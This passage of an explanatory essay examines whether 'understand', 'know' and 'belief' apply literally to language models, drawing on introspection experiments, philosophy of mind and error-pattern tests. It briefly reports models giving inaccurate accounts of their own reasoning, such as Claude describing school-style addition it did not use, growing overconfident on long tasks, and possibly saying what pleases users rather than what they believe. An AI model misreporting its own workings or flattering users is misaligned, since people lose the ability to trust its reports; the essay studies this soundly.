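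Even perfect introspection wouldn't be enough for a model to know its limits, since a model can accurately report a false belief. Introspection would be most useful for gaps in knowledge that an outsider couldn't predict, such as a fact that one model missed in training but similar models learned. Ashuach and colleagues found their small advantage in these cases.

### What is a model's own word worth?

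Chatbots sometimes say that they understand things differently from people. This may be true, but whether the statement is evidence depends on how likely a model would be to make it if it were false. In symbols, the strength of the evidence is

P(statement | it is true) / P(statement | it is false).

If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and hearing the statement should not change anyone's mind.

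A model is probably about as likely to claim an alien form of understanding whether or not it has one. Lindsey notes that training text contains many demonstrations of introspection, which give models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents" whether or not they are. It also includes decades of science fiction about machine minds and many essays on how AI differs from us. A model that predicts text well can produce such a claim with no access to how it works. Post-training also influences what an assistant says about itself, and statements from a model trained to deny having any understanding would be no more reliable.

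A correct report of an injected concept is much better evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 gave one in about 20% of trials with an injection and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without one. Its false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, which would make correct reports more than 6 times as frequent with an injection as false alarms are without one. This applies only to the part of the report that Lindsey could check. Claude also described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up.

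Nobody has comparable rates for "I understand this differently", because researchers can't switch a model's way of understanding on and off. They could train two models on the same descriptions of AI but make them solve a task by different methods, then ask each how it does the task. If the answers differed in line with the methods, and neither model had been given a description of its own method, a model's account of how it understands would begin to count as evidence. More specific accounts are easier to check. For example, researchers can trace a model's calculation to check a report that it estimated a sum and worked out the last digit separately.

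## Are words such as "understand" and "know" literal here?

When a phone's battery runs out, people say that the phone has died. They correctly infer that it won't ring, but they don't infer that it is gone for good. People also say that ChatGPT knows the capital of France. They might mean this exactly as they would of a person, or "knows" might be like "died", a convenient word that supports some of its usual conclusions but not others.

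The word "literally" can also be misread. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because it only predicts sequences. Some readers took this as a claim about the ultimate nature of such systems. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replied that he was talking about the use of words. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that it isn't always appropriate to apply the word "belief" to what a model says, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing.

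### Taking the words at face value

Cappelen and Dever defend the most literal reading. They argue from ordinary observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They add that having some mental abilities implies having others. In their view, anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things also believes them. Answering is also an action, which requires intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they deliberately leave consciousness out of the discussion.

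Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say AI systems "understand" or "know" things are not speaking loosely. A cook who says that dinner will be ready in an hour will admit under questioning that it may take 55 minutes. But if someone says that Claude found a mistake in her work, and a friend asks whether it really found one, she will usually say yes and describe the mistake. Loose talk also goes with words such as "roughly", whereas "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that its answer was slightly off the point. People don't seem to be pretending either. Children who use leaves as teacups get tired of the game or change its rules halfway through, and chatbot users do neither.

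These tests show that speakers mean what they say, but people can sincerely say false things. For most of history, anyone who said that the Sun moved around the Earth would have stood by it. Cappelen and Dever claim only that such evidence is decent, and accept that it isn't decisive. The link between answering and having goals also gives anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has goals a reason to doubt that it really answers.

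The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard that depends less on what speakers mean. A mental description fits a system if it explains and predicts the system's behaviour well, whatever is inside the system. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by tracing its code. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes its value as helping people draw useful inferences about unfamiliar things.

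In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply this standard to language models. They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Beliefs and desires have to be considered together, because a belief that it will rain predicts that someone will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. The most serious problem with attributing them to models, in their view, is that a slight change in a prompt can change what a model says, while a person who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't change her mind when someone rewords the question.

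Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poetry the model wrote yesterday. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the model's behavior in all the conversations, which would make the changing answers "evidence of lying". Both replies let us say the model has beliefs, but they make those beliefs less useful. If every conversation has its own agent, a belief in one conversation predicts nothing about the next, and if the model often says what it doesn't believe, its words are poor evidence of its beliefs.

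*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further, concluding that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. These agents are programs that use a language model to pursue goals and keep their plans and memories as ordinary text. The paper bases its conclusion on the fact that one can predict what they will do by reading their stated goals and plans. It allows that they might not have beliefs and desires on one kind of account, because they differ so much from people internally.

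### Choosing other words

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject nearly all of this vocabulary. They write that AI "does not actually answer your questions" and object to saying that it makes mistakes. Their case rests partly on what models are. In the Carnegie Council interview *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, Bender restates her argument that a language model learns the form of language but not its meaning, so the claim that it understands "cannot possibly be true".

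Bender and Inie also object on practical grounds. A sentence such as "ChatGPT helps the students" leaves out the people who built the system and those who chose to use it, so nobody seems responsible when its output is wrong. They add that words for thoughts and feelings encourage people to trust a system too much. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and asking what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

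Bender and Inie borrow an example from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. This is good advice, and research on models' internal features often follows it. A feature starts out as a number in a list, and researchers must test whether a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" fits it. But McDermott objected to the word only "until proven innocent", which implies that evidence could justify using it. Bender and Inie are stricter. They say that even flawless performance of a task would not make a system intelligent.

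Shanahan is more permissive. He thinks it is natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote a paper that nobody has heard of, and that it would be hopeless to talk about weights and strings of text instead. But he cautions that the word "belief" originally applies to situations in which someone finds something out and acts on it. A person who is asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can walk over, look inside and answer. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this, so calling its states beliefs needs a caveat. Shanahan says the need for caution gradually lessens for systems that can take in images, fetch web pages or run code, and lessens further for those that control a robot. Many current models can do all of these things except control a robot, so by his standard the word fits them better than it fitted the first version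 of ChatGPT.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest another way to keep the ordinary words. A chatbot plays a character, and the words describe that character. Suppose a user asks a model to play a medieval monk, and the monk says he has never heard of electricity. The monk doesn't know about electricity, although the model can explain it once the game ends. Cappelen and Dever object that playing a part is a sophisticated mental act. An actor needs beliefs about the character and a plan for portraying it, so this account seems to credit the model with more mental states. The objection applies only if the model plays a part in the same sense as an actor does. Even if role-play is only a comparison, a chatbot's "I don't know" may describe its character rather than the information it can retrieve.

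Others want to change the concepts. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by David Chalmers to look for "generalized propositional attitudes" in models, which would resemble beliefs and desires but lack features specific to people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended removing human-like descriptions of AI from scientific papers.

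Words can safely acquire new senses. "Memory" now has an exact meaning in computing, and nobody expects a computer's memory to fade with age or cause nostalgia. But that meaning took time to develop, and "understanding" has no such definition for AI systems, so readers will fill in what they know about people. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who says that a metaphor can die when it becomes "so common that we forget it is a metaphor". A newly coined word avoids this problem, but readers learn nothing from it until someone explains what it implies.

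### A test based on inferences

When we say that a person understands or knows something, we can usually infer what she will do next, where she is likely to go wrong, how to correct her and when to trust her. The same words are literal for an AI system to the extent that these inferences also hold for it.

This test uses Dennett's idea of prediction but extends it to failures and corrections, where human descriptions of AI are most likely to mislead. It also treats being literal as a matter of degree, as Shanahan's series of systems does. People can use it to judge what they can safely conclude when someone uses the word "understand", but it doesn't define understanding. Block's giant table of conversations could pass it, and anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness will say it leaves out the essential part.

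### Can a model know that it does not know?

Philosophers generally agree that a true belief isn't always knowledge. For example, someone who correctly guessed the winner of a race didn't know who would win. According to reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, a true belief is knowledge if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. So a person with good eyesight can know that there is a tree in front of her without knowing anything about how eyes work.

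On this account, Claude would not need any insight into its own workings to know that it doesn't know who Michael Batkin is, as long as its signal for unfamiliar names was reliable. How reliable the signal is depends on which questions we count. It works well for names Claude has never encountered, but less well for questions about people in general, because a familiar name can trigger an answer even when Claude lacks the fact, as happened with Andrej Karpathy's papers. Philosophers call this the generality problem. We can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, each description gives a different success rate, and reliabilism doesn't specify which one to use. For an AI system, a sensible choice is to count all the questions for which people will rely on the signal.

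GPT-4o did badly by this standard when it had the option to abstain from multiple-choice questions. It declined 566 of 1,000 questions and would probably have got about 337 of those right. Some would have been lucky guesses among the four options. If it knew k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, then

k + (566 − k) / 4 = 337,

which makes k about 261. So if each abstention meant "I don't know the answer", GPT-4o was wrong about itself on roughly 46% of the questions it declined. An abstention could instead mean "I'm not sure enough to answer", which is a more modest claim and harder to show false.

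Knowledge also normally requires belief, and a signal that makes a model decline to answer may not be a belief. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief-like states. The state should be accurate, it should be consistent with the system's related states, researchers should be able to read it in the same way across different subjects, and the system should use it. Herrmann and Levinstein were writing about beliefs about the world, but their conditions are useful here too. The unknown-name features in Gemma 2 do fairly well on three of them. They track whether the model has facts about a name, they work for players, films, cities and songs alike, and they affect whether the model answers. They do worse on consistency. When researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, it leaned towards "yes". If a person said she had never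 heard of someone and then said she was sure she knew him, we wouldn't know what she believed.

Some philosophers think that a true belief can come from a reliable source and still not be knowledge. Laurence BonJour imagined a man with reliable clairvoyance who comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. The man has no evidence for this and no reason to think he is clairvoyant. BonJour concluded that he doesn't know where the president is, because from his own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch.

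Cappelen and Dever try to show that models can have reasons. An English speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and her sense that it sounds wrong gives her evidence that it is. They suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way may likewise be evidence for the model. The model would know the capital of Mongolia partly because it is disposed to say "Ulaanbaatar".

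This suggestion works poorly for ignorance. Outside the chat format, Claude continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". If a disposition to say something is enough for belief, Claude believed that Batkin plays pickleball. In a chat, a different mechanism, which responds to unfamiliar names, stopped it from saying so. That mechanism's output is therefore a better candidate for Claude's reason. People often have no better reason. If asked who received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, most could say only that no name comes to mind. If we accept that from a person, we can't demand much more from a model, except that its words depend on the mechanism's output and don't just imitate what people say.

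### Four sentences

**"It represents the board."** We expect a person who has an Othello board in mind to choose legal moves, and to choose different ones if she comes to think a disc has changed colour. Both expectations hold for Othello-GPT, the network that learned the game from lists of moves. We would also expect the person's mistakes in play to come from mistakes about the board. Millière and Buckner describe how to check this in a model, using grammar as their example. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can see whether its activations also represent the subject as plural, and whether correcting them corrects the verb. The same check would work for illegal moves in Othello.

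Other expectations fail. A person could use her mental board to say who holds more edge squares, but similar networks did not readily use theirs for new tasks. A friend can also correct her by telling her that a disc is white, while researchers have to edit the network's activations. These failures matter less because "represents" requires little. A paper map represents a city, even though it can't be corrected by telling it about a mistake. The sentence is literally true of the network in roughly the way it is true of a map, with the important difference that the network itself uses its representation.

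**"It understands addition."** This sentence is a fair guide to what Claude can do, but a poor guide to how it does it. We expect someone who understands addition to solve sums she hasn't seen, and to recognise when a problem in another subject calls for one. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like this when it used its features for sums to predict the year of a journal volume. But we would also expect her to be able to say how she got 95 from 36 and 59, and Claude described the school method when it had used another. So while reminding a child to carry the 1 may fix her mistake, the same reminder can help Claude only if it writes out its working.

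If Claude 3.5 Haiku "knows that it does not know this person," we would expect it to decline to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, which it did, and to answer after reading an article about him. An Anthropic model from 2022 showed part of this pattern, since its estimate that it knew an answer rose sharply when researchers gave it a relevant article. But it would be a mistake to give more weight to what Claude 3.5 Haiku says about people whose names it recognizes, as we would with a colleague who admits that she has never heard of Batkin, because a familiar name could make the model answer without the facts.

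**"It realises it is out of its depth."** A person who realises this slows down, asks for help or stops, and her confidence falls as her attempts fail. Several leading models in 2025 instead became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, only one model delegated well enough to help its team. Some newer models are better at declining factual questions. Two versions of Gemini 4, for example, rarely give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. But declining to state a fact is much easier than noticing, an hour into a repair, that the repair is going badly. For the models in those studies, the sentence is close to a metaphor, and someone who took it literally might leave a model to work alone on a task it is failing.

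### Can anyone refute "non-human understanding"?

Someone who believes that models have a non-human form of understanding could count every success as understanding and every failure as a sign of how alien that understanding is. If no result could count against the claim, the successes would not be evidence for it.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a case in which ChatGPT 3.5 was asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It named a man who had supposedly walked from Dover to Calais in about five hours. Asked next whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered that this was impossible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called similar answers from GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless". Cappelen and Dever reply that bad performance doesn't prove the absence of a mind, since children say bizarre things and adults hold on to beliefs despite evidence against them.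 They argue that it is very hard to find a standard that rules out models without also ruling out people. This is a fair reply to anyone who only counts mistakes. But if no pattern of mistakes could show that a model lacks a mind, the successes they observe in ChatGPT are also weaker evidence that it has one.

Bender's denial has a similar problem. Her argument about form and meaning applies however well a model performs, so no test result could refute it. That is acceptable for an argument about what meaning is, but it also means that models' mistakes can't support it.

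To make the claim testable, its defenders need to apply it to a particular subject, say what structure the system uses, and predict its errors before looking at them. Addition shows how. A person who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. Claude would get 85 too if its rough estimate slipped from 92 to 88, because 85 is then the nearest number ending in 5. A single wrong answer can't distinguish the two methods, but a large collection of wrong answers could:

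| How the system adds two-digit numbers | Which sums should go wrong | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| School method, sometimes forgetting to carry | Only sums that need carrying, such as 36 + 59 | Ten too low |
| Rough estimate combined with the last digit | Also sums without carrying, such as 32 + 45 | Ten too high or ten too low |
| Memorised answers | Sums that are rare in the training text | No fixed pattern |

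If Claude's errors in sums it did in one step were always ten too low and occurred only in sums that require carrying, that would be evidence against the claim that it adds in a non-human way. Errors concentrated in rare sums would be evidence that it doesn't understand addition at all.

The claim is harder to test where people can't describe the system's method, but they can still check its predictions. Physicists can calculate how the planets would move if the Sun's mass doubled. A network that understood gravity in its own way should be able to predict those orbits, even if nobody could follow how it did so. If the network trained on planetary orbits got them wrong, that would count against any suggestion that it had discovered an alien physics too strange for symbolic regression to express.
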